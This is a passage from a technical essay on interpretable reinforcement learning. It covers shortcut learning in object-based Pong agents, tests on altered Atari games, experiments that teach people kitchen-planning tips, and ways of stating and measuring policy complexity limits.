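Training therefore gives the agent almost no incentive to rely on the ball's position instead of the shortcut. The shortcut fails only when the opponent is far from the ball's height, which rarely happens in ordinary play. If the opponent instead stayed at 60 after its shot, an agent using the shortcut would stop 90 pixels from where the ball arrives.

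### Taking the opponent out of the vocabulary

Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. They then tested all the agents in a version of Pong where the opponent still plays but is invisible.

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network that sees the screen | 16.4 | about as bad as random play |
| SCoBots with all concepts | 17.2 | about as bad as random play |
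| SCoBots without the opponent | 17.5 | can still play |
| Human | 14.6 | – |
| Random play | −20.7 | – |

The gap between 17.2 and 17.5 is well within the variation between runs, so removing the opponent did not visibly lower scores in the ordinary game. A perfect score would be only 3.5 points above the restricted agents' average.

An agent that doesn't know where the opponent is can't aim for the space the opponent leaves open. The researchers report that the new agents win by returning steep shots, which are hard to catch. A ball that hits the middle of the paddle comes back flat, and the opponent reaches it easily. To return a steep shot, the agent has to hit the ball with the outer three pixels at either end of the paddle, and the opponent still catches roughly one in five of these shots.

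The restriction changed what the agent watches more clearly than it changed how the agent plays. The unrestricted agents also had to get the ball past the opponent to score 17.2, so they probably used steep shots too. Both kinds of agent may move in much the same way in ordinary Pong and differ only in situations that training rarely produces.

The researchers also removed several other concepts from the Pong agents, including colour, orientation and speed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the opponent. However, none of these other removals would obviously help an agent play against an invisible opponent.

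### Seeing the shortcut and ruling it out

Reading the tree revealed the shortcut, which the usual method of explaining a deep network, importance maps, had not revealed. These maps highlight the parts of the screen that influence a decision. They marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent playing properly.

But the readable policy was no better than the deep network's. SCoBots with the full vocabulary took the same shortcut and failed just as badly when the opponent disappeared. Requiring named objects and relations did not change the strategy, but reading the tree showed someone which object to delete, and deleting that object changed the strategy.

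If the vocabulary leaves out the opponent, a policy can't include the rule "go to the opponent's height", so the agent has to use the ball. In the experiment, training then found a policy that scored as well as the earlier one. This doesn't show that the new policy is the best possible with the smaller vocabulary, or that the shortcut was the best possible with the larger one. As with age in the triage trees, the best score with the full vocabulary can't be lower than the best score with the smaller one.

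In a separate experiment, the researchers also got rid of the shortcut without deleting the opponent, by giving the agent extra reward for staying level with the ball. They meant this to speed up learning, since a random agent hits a winning shot only about once in 2,230 steps, but they observed that the resulting agents didn't rely on the opponent.

In Kangaroo, another of the nine games, reading the policy helped, but a smaller vocabulary might not have. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so the agents tended to stay there and punch. The monkeys matter in this game, and the problem was the reward. When the researchers added a reward for moving towards the joey, the agents completed the level every time.

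### Complexity hidden in the features

A tree over named relations may be short only because the relations replace many tests. With the vertical distance as a feature, the rule "move up if the ball is above the paddle" needs one test. If the tree can test only the two heights separately, each of which runs from 34 to 190, it could use nine tests to divide the ball's range into ten bands of about 16 pixels, then one more test per band to compare the paddle's height with the middle of the band. This takes 19 tests and gives a slightly cruder rule.

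The number of tests in a tree is a useful measure of simplicity only if people can also understand the features being tested. Most people would accept a distance as a fair feature because they can judge it at a glance. But a designer could also add a feature called "best move", which would shrink any tree to almost nothing.

Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations to measure how much their trees depend on them. The trees did worse in six of the nine games, while the neural networks did noticeably worse in only one. The networks could still compute distances from the positions.

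The object detector is a bigger worry. In the main experiments, a program called OCAtari read the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory, so no detector had to interpret an image. An agent with a camera would probably need a neural network to detect objects, and nobody could read that network as they read the tree. If the network mistook one object for another, the tree's explanation would be clear but based on a false description of the scene.

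The researchers reply that dividing the policy into stages lets people inspect each stage's output. Someone can compare the list of objects with the screen without understanding how the detector works, and the relations are fixed formulas. The researchers also tested imperfect detection by hiding 5% of objects and adding random errors, typically about three pixels, to the positions. The agents learned about as well as they did without these errors in every game except Kangaroo.

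This is only a partial answer, because the agents in that test were the neural networks, before VIPER turned them into trees, and the errors were simulated. The researchers acknowledge that replacing OCAtari with a learned detector after training lowers performance. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) goes further by building SCoBots whose detectors learn without labelled examples, with a set of rules in place of the tree. But *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) again supplies its agents with the objects. In their proposal for a workshop on interpretable reinforcement learning, Kohler and colleagues had called for methods that learn readable states as well as readable policies.

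Choosing the concepts also takes work that the size of the tree doesn't reflect. The researchers chose them separately for each game. In Skiing and Kangaroo, for instance, the agents with a reduced vocabulary could use only the two objects nearest the player. Some games need concepts that the list lacks. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent has to find its way through a maze, but a list of objects and distances doesn't describe the walls.

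Even when the objects are supplied, the list can be too long for a simple policy. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* copied neural networks into trees, linear rules and smaller networks. Describing Pong's objects took 20 numbers, and a tree gave the best balance of readability and score. Seaquest, a submarine game, took 180 numbers, and none of the copies solved it. The same study states that Pong requires "a minimum level of interpretability", but this can only apply to the copies, because the neural network they were copied from had already solved the game.

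### Tests on altered games

The invisible opponent is one of many changes that *HackAtari* (2024) makes to Atari games by overwriting their memory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) used a larger set of these changes to test agents trained only on the original games. The two papers share authors, so the second isn't an independent check.

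In the altered Pong, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. This should make the game easier, because the opponent is often out of position when the ball comes back. The table shows typical scores for six neural networks whose only input is the screen. DQN, C51, i-DQN and MDQN are forms of Q-learning, PPO uses policy gradients, and IMPALA learns from many games running in parallel.

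| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA hardly changed, so an agent can avoid depending on the shortcut without a restricted vocabulary. However, IMPALA was much weaker than most of the others in the ordinary game.

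Blüml and colleagues also recruited more than 120 people. Each person practised one of 15 games, then played both the original and an altered version. Average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 games, including Pong, so the agents' losses are probably not because the altered games were harder.

SCoBots held up better than the neural networks when the games were altered. Their overall drop in score was about 20%, the smallest of any agent tested, and they lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games that people also played. Changes of colour had little effect on agents that work from lists of objects. But when the rules or the behaviour of other characters changed, all the object-based agents, including SCoBots, lost much of their score in most games.

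These percentages compare each agent with its own original score, so they don't show which agent plays best. The results also don't distinguish between SCoBots with all the concepts and those whose vocabulary an expert had reduced. That matters because only the reduced vocabulary helped in the first Pong experiment.

Kangaroo shows how much a fault in the reward can matter once the game changes. When the monkeys and their coconuts are removed, the player can walk safely to the joey. The six neural networks scored between about 6,200 and 14,300 in the original game, but 81 or less in this version. Their scores had to fall somewhat because there were no monkeys left to punch, but the agents could still have earned points by collecting fruit and reaching the joey.

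Researchers still use such tests. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains object-based agents on 13 Atari games, including Pong, and evaluates them on altered versions. *JAXtari* (2026), which rebuilds Atari-style games so researchers can edit the rules directly, still describes generalization as a central challenge for reinforcement learning. Blüml and colleagues warn that agents may overfit to the particular changes in their altered games as those games become popular.

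## A kitchen game: rules that people must carry out

A computer carries out a short policy exactly, but a person may ignore it, misread it, or follow it and then make a mistake somewhere else. A rule that people have to carry out should therefore be judged by the return they achieve after hearing it. The ventilator rules were also meant for people, but the simulations assumed that staff would apply them perfectly.

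Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, measured what people achieve with different rules in an online game about running a kitchen. (Osbert Bastani also helped design VIPER.)

### A better rule can lose

Let H(ρ) be the policy people follow after someone tells them the rule ρ. The objective is then

maximise J(H(ρ)) over all rules ρ that are short enough to tell people

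In an invented example, people without advice take 40 steps to finish a job. Anyone who follows rule A takes 34 steps, and anyone who follows rule B takes 36. Half of the people who hear rule A follow it, while 90% of those who hear rule B do.

- Telling people A: 0.5 × 34 + 0.5 × 40 = 37 steps on average
- Telling people B: 0.9 × 36 + 0.1 × 40 = 36.4 steps on average

A is the better policy, but B is the better rule to teach, because A would do better than B only if more than 60% of people followed it.

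Which rule is better to teach also depends on what people already do. Suppose 70% of them follow B without being told, so the average without advice is 37.2 steps. Telling everyone to follow B still gives an average of 36.4, which saves only 0.8 steps. If we teach A instead, and half of the people follow it while the rest carry on as before, the average is 35.6, so A is now the better rule to teach. The share of people who follow a rule is therefore a poor measure of its value unless we know how many would have done the same anyway.

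### Running a kitchen without a chef

In the kitchen game, the player manages three virtual workers who have to make four burgers. Each burger needs chopping, cooking and plating, in that order. At every time step, the player decides which task, if any, to give each idle worker. The reward is −1 per step until the last burger is ready, so the best policy finishes the burgers in the fewest steps.

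| Worker | Steps to chop | Steps to cook | Steps to plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Players don't know these times at first and learn how long a worker needs for a task only by assigning it. With all three workers, the best plan takes 20 steps. The chef never plates and the server never cooks, even if that means the server stands idle for a while.

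In the harder version, the chef leaves after two rounds. The best plan now takes 34 steps, and the server has to cook two of the four burgers. Players who have just learned to keep the server away from the stove must do the opposite. (The times in the table don't explain this by themselves. They would allow a finish in 27 steps with the server cooking only once, so the game presumably has delays or other rules as well.)

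The researchers recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave them bonuses for finishing quickly. First, 355 people played without choosing from any advice, which supplied data on how people normally play. Another 2,328 people completed the main experiment. Of these, 1,317 played three rounds with full staff, and 1,011 played two rounds with full staff and four without the chef.

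The researchers randomly assigned the players in each version to one of four groups. One group got no tip, and another got a tip chosen by the researchers' algorithm. A third got the tip that earlier players most often recommended, and the last got a tip from a simpler algorithm designed to imitate the optimal policy. In the version where the chef leaves, every group saw the same tip for the first two rounds, so the groups differed only after the chef had gone.

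### Choosing one tip

A tip has the form "if ψ(s), take action a", where ψ is a condition on the state s. It changes what people do only in states where the condition holds. Let π_H be people's present policy, and π_H ⊕ ρ the same policy with the tip ρ followed wherever it applies. The aim is to find the tip ρ that maximizes J(π_H ⊕ ρ).

Testing every possible tip on people would be too expensive, so the researchers estimate the improvement from existing records of play. They start from the identity for lost return and arrive at

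J(π_H ⊕ ρ) − J(π_H) ≈ E Σ [ Q\*(s, action under the tip) − Q\*(s, person's own action) ]

where the sum runs over the states people visit now. A tip scores well if it applies often and corrects mistakes that waste a lot of time. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a neural network to play the game well, because the game has too many states to solve exactly.
2. Estimate Q, the return from each action if the network takes over afterwards.
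3. Score simple rules, such as "give the cooking of burger 2 to the server", on the states that the slowest quarter of players met.
4. Combine the rules for the same task and worker into tips such as "server should cook twice", and choose the tip with the highest total.

The algorithm also discards tips that rarely apply or that usually conflict with the network. In early trials, players couldn't use several tips at once, so the researchers settled on one.

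The simpler algorithm replaces Q with a count of how often the optimal policy takes each action. Bastani and colleagues describe this as looking for the most frequent difference between what people do and what the optimal policy does. Like DAgger, it ignores how much each difference affects performance, so it may recommend a common action that hardly matters.

Using Q also has a weakness, because it assumes that the player makes no more mistakes after following the tip. Suppose the traveller in the two-road example always turns right and hears the tip "turn left at A". The tip is worth 2 by the formula, but a traveller who follows it and changes nothing else ends in the pit and loses 18. The tip is correct, but it helps only someone who can work out the rest of the short road.

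### What the players achieved

The table shows the average number of steps in the final round, taken from the study's *Online Appendix*. The last column, from an earlier version of the study, *Learning Best Practices* (2020), gives the share of players who achieved the best possible time without the chef.

| Source of the tip | Tip with full staff | Steps | Tip without the chef | Steps | Reached 34 steps |
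|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tip | – | 23.86 | – | 37.82 | 0.5% |
| Algorithm using Q | Chef should never plate | 22.99 | Server should cook twice | 37.14 | 19% |
| Earlier players | Strategically leave some workers idle | 24.06 | Server should cook once | 37.62 | 1.1% |
| Algorithm counting actions | Chef should chop once | 24.04 | Sous-chef should plate twice | 38.37 | 1.0% |

The tips chosen using Q gave the best results in both kitchens, and closed about a fifth of the gap between players without a tip and the optimum. (The main paper reports a slightly better average for this tip with full staff, 22.5 steps.) Players who were told that the server should cook twice also learned faster. They averaged 38.19 steps in their first round without the chef, while players without a tip needed three rounds to do as well.

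Most of the average gain seems to come from a minority of players who worked out the whole plan. If 19% of the group with the tip took 34 steps, the other 81% must have averaged about 37.9, which is no better than the group without a tip. This comparison is a little unfair, because it removes the best players from only the group with the tip.

The tip "Sous-chef should plate twice" is part of the optimal plan, but players who saw it were slower than players who saw no tip. The researchers suggest that it comes too late to help, since plating happens near the end of the game and the main bottleneck is cooking. A designer who checked only whether the tip agrees with the optimal policy would have approved it.

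The tip from earlier players, to have the server cook once, is better than never letting the server cook, but it doesn't go far enough. Asking only the best players wouldn't have helped, because the top 5% gave the same tip as everyone else.

The results include only 1,011 of the 1,965 people who attempted the version where the chef leaves. People were excluded if they failed an attention check or took more than 45 steps in a round, among other reasons, so the results are limited evidence of how the tips affect people who struggle most. The four groups ended up with between 244 and 271 players each, which gives some reassurance that no tip made far more players leave than the others did.

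### Following a tip and using it

Players followed "server should cook once" much more often than "server should cook twice", but the second tip produced faster times. The likely reason is the same as in the example with rules A and B. Players without a tip let the server cook once about as often as players told to, so that tip added little.

The share of players who followed "server should cook twice" more than doubled as they gained experience over the four rounds. Several wrote afterwards that they had ignored the rule at first because the server was slow at cooking, then tried it and finished sooner. Everyone could understand the rule from the start, but they lacked a reason to believe it and a plan for the other tasks.

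To see whether players learned anything beyond their tip, the researchers checked how often players followed other parts of the optimal plan. Players told that the server should cook twice were more likely than the other groups to have the server chop only once, which no tip had mentioned. They also often had the sous-chef plate twice. Players told only about plating did not discover that the server should cook twice.

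This suggests that a good tip can help people find the rest of a strategy, although part of the effect may be automatic. A server who spends 24 steps cooking has less time to chop, so the sous-chef does more of the chopping. The researchers also report that players given this tip became less likely to have the server cook exactly once, which necessarily happens when more of them have the server cook twice.

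In a follow-up with 1,496 players, the researchers tried to get more people to follow the tip. They gave one group the maximum bonus for following it in the first two rounds without the chef. This raised the share who followed the tip in the final round by 18 percentage points, even though this bonus had ended by then. But the group finished only 0.4 steps sooner on average. Another group got the same bonus and a message that most of the best players followed the tip. The share who followed it rose by 13 points, and the average time hardly changed.

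Bastani and colleagues conclude that getting people to follow a tip may not improve their performance, because they also need to know how to fit it into their plan. This is plausible, but the follow-up is weak evidence for it. Their algorithm predicted that the tip would save the average player about 1.8 steps. If an additional 18% of players follow it, the expected saving averaged over the whole group is only about 0.3 steps, close to the 0.4 they measured. For the group with the bonus and the message, the expected saving is about 0.2 steps, too small for the experiment to distinguish reliably from zero.

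Unlike most workplaces, the kitchen also has no randomness, so a player who repeats a plan gets the same result and can soon tell whether a strange tip works. A nurse or a delivery driver may need to try a tip many times before its benefit stands out from ordinary variation. The researchers expect their findings to carry over to such jobs, but acknowledge that people would need more experience to work out the best strategy.

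### Flowcharts for planning

A single tip leaves most decisions to the person. In *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder instead gave people flowcharts to guide them through a planning task. A policy in such a task specifies what information to look up next and when to stop looking and decide.

The program AI-Interpret takes a strategy that reinforcement learning has already found and translates it into a readable rule, aiming to preserve the strategy. The experiments therefore test whether people can use a readable version of a good strategy, but not whether a different strategy would have made a better flowchart.

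The flowcharts improved people's planning in three kinds of task. They also helped more than the usual training, which tells people after a mistake what the right decision would have been.

People who use a flowchart may still fall short of the optimum. For a rule ρ that covers every decision, the shortfall has two parts:

J(π\*) − J(H(ρ)) = [ J(π\*) − J(ρ) ] + [ J(ρ) − J(H(ρ)) ]

The first bracket is the return lost because the rule is not the optimal policy, and the second is the return lost because people don't carry it out exactly. Suppose people with a flowchart earn 60% of the optimum. If a computer following the same flowchart earned 90%, 10 points of the shortfall would come from the flowchart and the other 30 from people's departures from it. A simpler flowchart might then raise people's scores even if it lowered the computer's. If the computer also earned 60%, better instructions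 for following the same flowchart would be unlikely to help, and the designer would need a better rule.

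## How to state a complexity limit and test what it costs

In the kitchen game, the researchers settled on one tip because players couldn't use several at once. Most designers don't have such a clear limit. They have to choose the form and size of the limit themselves, then find out how much it reduces return and whether people can follow the resulting policy.

### Caps, prices and floors

Besides a complexity cap or a complexity price λ, designers can set a floor r for the return and look for the smallest policy that reaches it:

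minimise c(π) over all policies π with J(π) ≥ r

Andriushchenko and colleagues used a floor when they cut a tree from 236 tests to 22 while staying within 1% of the optimum.

The choice of form can change the policy. Suppose the best returns with zero, one and two tests are 5, 5.5 and 7.

| Tests | Best return | Score at λ = 0.4 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
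| 1 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 7 | 6.2 | 5 | 3.8 |

The one-test policy beats the policy with no tests only if λ is below 0.5, and it beats the two-test policy only if λ is above 1.5. No value of λ meets both conditions, so one test is never the best choice. As λ rises past 1, the best policy switches from two tests to none. A cap of one test, or a floor of 5.5, selects the one-test policy directly.

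No penalty per test makes the one-test policy the best choice, because the second test adds more return (1.5) than the first (0.5). This happens when tests are useful mainly in combination, as in the XOR task. If each extra test adds less return than the one before, every size is best under some penalty. On the 12×12 lake, OMDT scored 0.34, 0.68 and 0.81 at depths two, three and four, so a penalty between 0.13 and 0.34 per level favours depth three of these three depths.

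Switching at random between the zero-test and two-test policies uses one test on average and earns 6, which is more than 5.5. One could use this to defend the penalty, but a person who switches would still have to learn the two-test policy, so the lower average number of tests doesn't make the rule easier to learn.

A penalty of λ per test avoids one fault of a cap. Under a cap of seven tests, the best policy may include a seventh test that adds almost nothing, and even a small penalty would remove it. However, λ is hard to choose. It depends on the units of reward, so a designer who doubles every reward has to double λ to get the same policy. The designer also has to judge how much return a test is worth, and few hospitals could say how many lives they would give up to make a triage rule one line shorter. A cap can be based on something more concrete, such as the number of lines that fit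 on a card. If there is enough computing time, the designer can find the best return at every size and compare them all before choosing.

*Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) applies something like a penalty for complexity while the tree is still growing. The method starts with a single leaf and keeps estimates of the gain from each possible test. It multiplies each estimate by how often the agent reaches that part of the tree, and adds the best test if the result passes a threshold. Otherwise it lowers the threshold slightly. After adding a test, it resets the threshold to its starting value.

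On a robot navigation task, this produced trees with about a tenth as many nodes as an earlier method, which added tests to represent values more accurately. The smaller trees also achieved higher returns. But judging one test at a time can give a different result from penalizing the finished tree for its size. In the example with returns of 5, 5.5 and 7, a fixed threshold of 0.6 would block the first test, which gains only 0.5, even though the two tests together gain 2, or 1 each. The falling threshold would eventually allow the first test, but the size of the tree then depends on how long training lasts.

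### What the limit has to specify

"Find the best small tree" is not yet a complete problem, because several choices that look like details can change the answer.

| What to fix | How it changed the answer in earlier examples |
|---|---|
| Policy class | A treatment plan that never steps down may be any length, while a tree of depth three has at most eight leaves |
| Features and tests | In the room with two doors, an optimal tree needs three tests if a test may add coordinates, and at least 99 if it may not |
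| Size measure | On the two roads, the best route switches at λ = 2 if the price applies to each test written, and at 2/3 if it applies to each test asked |
| Starting distribution | "Always left" overtakes "always right" once 46% of travellers start at junction C |
| Random policies | In the four-square grid, a rule with no tests earns 98.27 with a coin and 49.75 without one |
| Memory | A traveller who can't see signposts earns 7 by remembering the last turn, and 5 otherwise |
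| Unavailable actions | If the agent may choose at random whenever the tree names an unavailable action, some very large problems need no tests |

Stated completely, the frozen lake problem is to find the tree with the highest discounted return from the top left corner, among deterministic, memoryless trees that use at most three tests before each move. Each test must compare the agent's row or column with a threshold.

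The size measure needs particular care because a limit on depth can rule out a tree that is quicker to use than one it allows. A tree with seven tests has a depth of three if it is balanced, but a depth of seven if it is a chain, where each test settles some cases and passes the rest to the next test. If the first test in the chain settles 90% of decisions, people answer at most 1.6 questions on average, compared with three in the balanced tree. A depth cap of three would still rule out the chain.

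Leaves can also differ in complexity, which a count of leaves doesn't measure. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) train trees whose leaves contain short formulas instead of fixed actions, because steering and throttle need numerical values. One leaf in a tree for landing a spacecraft sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2. With the number of leaves fixed at eight, the return rose as the formulas used more features. In a related comparison on the same task, trees scored 190 with one feature per formula, 258 with two, and 301 with all eight features. A score of 200 counts as a successful landing.

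### Working out the action by hand

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as how well someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanation. Kohler and colleagues instead describe it in their workshop proposal as the time a person needs to compute the output. Both are worth measuring, since a person can compute an output quickly but get it wrong.

A nurse at a bedside has to work out one action from a policy, while an inspector has to read the whole policy. Zachary Lipton drew this distinction in 2018. It matters most for trees, because a shallow tree can still be very large, as in the maze theorem.

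Studies with people are expensive, so most researchers use a stand-in that a computer can measure.

| Stand-in | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | The most tests needed for one action | The length of the whole policy |
| Tests or leaves | The length of the whole tree | How much of the tree one decision uses |
| Program length | The length of any policy, once written as code | Whether the features mean anything to the reader |
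| Running time | The amount of calculation for one action | Which calculations people find hard |

A policy for driving a car out of a valley shows the problem with running time. At each step, it calculates three scores from the car's position p and velocity v, and takes the action with the highest score:

- 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630
- −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

At p = −0.5 and v = 0.02, the scores are about −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy takes the third action. A computer does the six multiplications almost as fast as six comparisons. Most people would need a calculator, and even then would struggle to see at a glance what the policy does at other positions and velocities.

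### Forty thousand policies in a common form

This valley policy comes from *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, a large attempt to compare different kinds of policy without asking people to read them. The researchers took trained neural networks from a public collection and copied them into four classes:

- linear rules like the one above
- decision trees with 4 to 128 nodes
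- "oblique" trees, whose tests use weighted sums of features
- small neural networks, with layers of 2 to 16 units

The experiments covered eight standard control tasks, four simulated robots and four Atari games, and produced about 40,000 policies. Some copies learned only from recordings of the teacher, and others learned through DAgger or the weighted version of it that VIPER uses. On the control tasks and robots, the copies trained only on recordings were worse than those trained with DAgger, as one would expect if errors compound.

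The researchers then rewrote the policies as plain Python programs that do one operation at a time, and measured each program's size in bytes and its running time per action. Without this rewriting, policies of the same class got nearly the same measurements however many parameters they had, because software libraries do large calculations efficiently.

Small networks matched their teachers most often on the control tasks, while trees did so most often on the Atari games. Small networks also gave the best balance of simplicity and return on Lunar Lander, as trees did on Pong, whether simplicity was measured by program size or running time. On Lunar Lander, the researchers could simplify the policy up to a point without losing any return.

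The researchers also tried to use facts about a task to predict how simple a good policy for it would be. The most useful fact was how many numbers describe a state, which accounted for 81% of the predictive weight for running time and 36% for program size.

The two stand-ins, running time and program size, can rank trees and networks differently. Trees are simpler than networks when measured by running time, but a network can have a shorter program than a tree with a similar number of parameters, because the tree's program has to list every branch.

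The researchers say their method leads to conclusions similar to those of user studies, but they compared their results with published findings and didn't ask anyone to read the 40,000 policies. Earlier studies had found trees easier to understand than equations, which fits the ranking by running time. Lipton had argued that a compact network can be easier to understand than a deep tree, which fits the ranking by size. If either ranking counts as agreement, the comparison could hardly have failed to find it. The finding about rewriting is better support, because the unmodified programs failed a real check. Their measurements barely differed between large and small trees, although people do distinguish the two.

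Neither stand-in shows which kind of policy a particular group of people will understand. They are more useful for comparing policies of the same class, where a shorter program usually means fewer steps of the same kind.

### What people could do with the policies

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) tested people on models that make predictions rather than policies that act. People worked out a model's output by hand, and then what it would be if the input changed. The researchers collected 930 answers per model for each task.

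| Model | Correct by hand | Correct after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 64% | 62% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% |

The tree's lead is far too large to be due to chance. Chance could explain the small difference between the weighted sum and the network on the first task. Even with the tree, people were wrong almost a quarter of the time, so people may still make many mistakes when applying a model they can follow in principle.

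Paleja and colleagues ran a similar test with driving policies. They gave 34 people a tree, the same tree written as a paragraph, and a neural network. Participants used each one to calculate the car's acceleration and lane change in three situations. They were more accurate with the tree than with the network, and much faster with either the tree or the paragraph. They also rated the tree and the paragraph as easier to interpret than the network. The researchers found no significant difference between the tree and the paragraph, which suggests that the drawing helped little.

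Practice didn't help in this study. Participants were fastest and most accurate on the first situation, perhaps because they got tired or the later situations involved more cars. A picture of the traffic didn't make the policies significantly easier to interpret either.

*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) found that the format of an explanation can matter, depending on the reader. In the study, 231 people watched short videos of a simulated car and predicted its next actions from five options. Each person answered four questions without help, then answered them again with an explanation in one of four formats: a tree, a text, a simplified text or a program.

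People with the tree got over one more question out of four right than people with either text. But they rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. People with little programming experience also predicted better with the simplified text than with the tree. A designer who tested a policy only on programmers could therefore choose the wrong format for nurses or drivers.

A high rating is weak evidence that people understand a policy. In the small questionnaire in *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), people who were more satisfied with an explanation also predicted more accurately, but the driving study found the opposite pattern across formats. Some studies measure only opinion. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) asked 19 AI experts which of four Pong policies they considered most interpretable,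 and told them they didn't have to read the policies carefully.

People may predict a policy's actions accurately without understanding it. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people traced a tree for playing Ms. Pac-Man. The tree uses tests such as "is feature 13 at most 0.81?", where feature 13 is a number produced by a neural network and has no agreed meaning. Someone can answer every question correctly without knowing whether the agent is chasing a pellet or running from a ghost. Here complexity is hidden in the features, a problem the Pong agents avoided by using named objects.

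Another weakness is that the researchers measured the return of the full trees but printed them only to depth three, to make them readable. The results therefore don't show that one tree is both readable and good at the game. The questions given to participants also don't fit the printed tree, because they include no value for the feature in its first test.

To check whether a stand-in for explainability works, researchers can change one aspect of a policy at a time and time the readers. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) did this for sets of rules, separately varying four properties that a leaf count can't distinguish: the number of lines, the number of terms in each line, how often conditions recurred, and whether a recurring idea had its own name.

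Some researchers now replace the human readers with language models, which are cheaper to test at scale. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* states the risk in its subtitle, "LLM Simulators Can Bypass Explanations". If a language model can guess the action from what it already knows about the task, its accuracy is weak evidence that the explanation would help a person.

A reviewer also has to notice when a predicted action is a bad idea, which none of these prediction tasks measures directly. A study could test this by showing people a policy with a known fault, such as VIPER's printed tree for the 12×12 lake, which moves down from a square directly above a hole. Researchers could record how many people find the fault and how long they take, then compare the results with those for a larger tree containing the same fault.

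### Separating the limit from the search

The shortfall of a simple policy π has two parts:

J(π\*) − J(π) = [ J(π\*) − J(best simple policy) ] + [ J(best simple policy) − J(π) ]

The first bracket is the price of interpretability, and the second is the loss from poor training or search.

Often nobody knows the best simple policy, but both losses can still be bounded. For policies of that size, let L be the highest return any method has found and U a proven upper limit on return, such as the one OMDT's solver provides. The price of interpretability is then between J(π\*) − U and J(π\*) − L, and the loss from poor search is between L − J(π) and U − J(π). If there is no better upper limit, U can be the unrestricted optimum, J(π\*).

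The results for VIPER's depth-three trees on the frozen lakes divide as follows, on the scale where the unrestricted optimum scores 1.

| Map | VIPER's total shortfall | Due to the depth limit | Due to VIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 8×8 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 12×12 | 0.81 | at most 0.32 | at least 0.49 |

Most of the shortfall on every map comes from how VIPER chose the tree, so VIPER's results alone would make small trees look worse at crossing ice than they are.

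A designer without a proven optimum can still compare the returns a method achieves at neighbouring size caps. If the return falls as the cap rises, the method has missed a better tree at the larger cap, as OMDT did on tic-tac-toe.

The designer should also repeat the whole process, including the training of any teacher, with different random seeds. Running one finished policy many times shows how much luck affects a single run, but not how much it affects which policy comes out of training. If the designer picks the best of many policies, its score will be partly luck, so the designer should retest it on new runs. The benchmark of copied policies used 100 new runs to retest each chosen policy.

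Tests under changed conditions can reveal faults that ordinary play hides, as the invisible opponent did in Pong. It also helps to report more than the return. Paleja and colleagues tested policies for joining and leaving a busy highway, with these results over ten runs:

| Policy | Parameters | Return | Unsafe lane changes | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 2 leaves, two features per formula | 23 | 900 | 7 | 0 |
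| Tree, 4 leaves, one feature per formula | 33 | 859 | 30 | 0 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, two features per formula | 49 | 911 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium network | 862 | 901 | 0 | 0 |
| Large network | 71,426 | 897 | 3 | 1 |

The two-leaf tree and the medium network have almost the same return, but only the two-leaf tree made unsafe lane changes. The four-leaf tree made none, so the two-leaf limit reduced safety more than it reduced the return. Ten runs are too few to show that the four-leaf tree is safe, since a fault that occurs once in 50 runs would usually not appear.

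### An example: pruning a tree with 1,024 leaves

Ringer and Tokic measured return against size by starting with a large tree and cutting it down. They copied one neural network per task into a tree with up to 1,024 leaves, then compared three ways of pruning it. One limits the depth, and another removes tests in places where nearly all the recorded actions already agree. Their own method, decision-tree adaptive constrained pruning, runs the policy after each cut to check its return:

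1. Run the tree and count how often the agent reaches each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree and keep the cut if the return is high enough.
4. If it is too low, split the batch in half and try each half separately.

After a successful cut, the method merges neighbouring leaves that give the same action.

Step 3 is needed because an agent may rarely visit a node that prevents a disaster. The required return depends on both the previous tree and the original one. Suppose the original tree has a return of 200, each cut may lower the return by at most 10, and the return may never fall below 160. After the first cut, the return must be at least 190. If it is exactly 190, it must be at least 180 after the second cut, and so on down to 160. Without the lower limit, many small losses could add up to a large one.

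For this rule, the paper's main text sets the limit at the higher of 160 and the last return minus 10, but the pseudocode in the appendix uses the lower of the two, which would let the return keep falling below 160.

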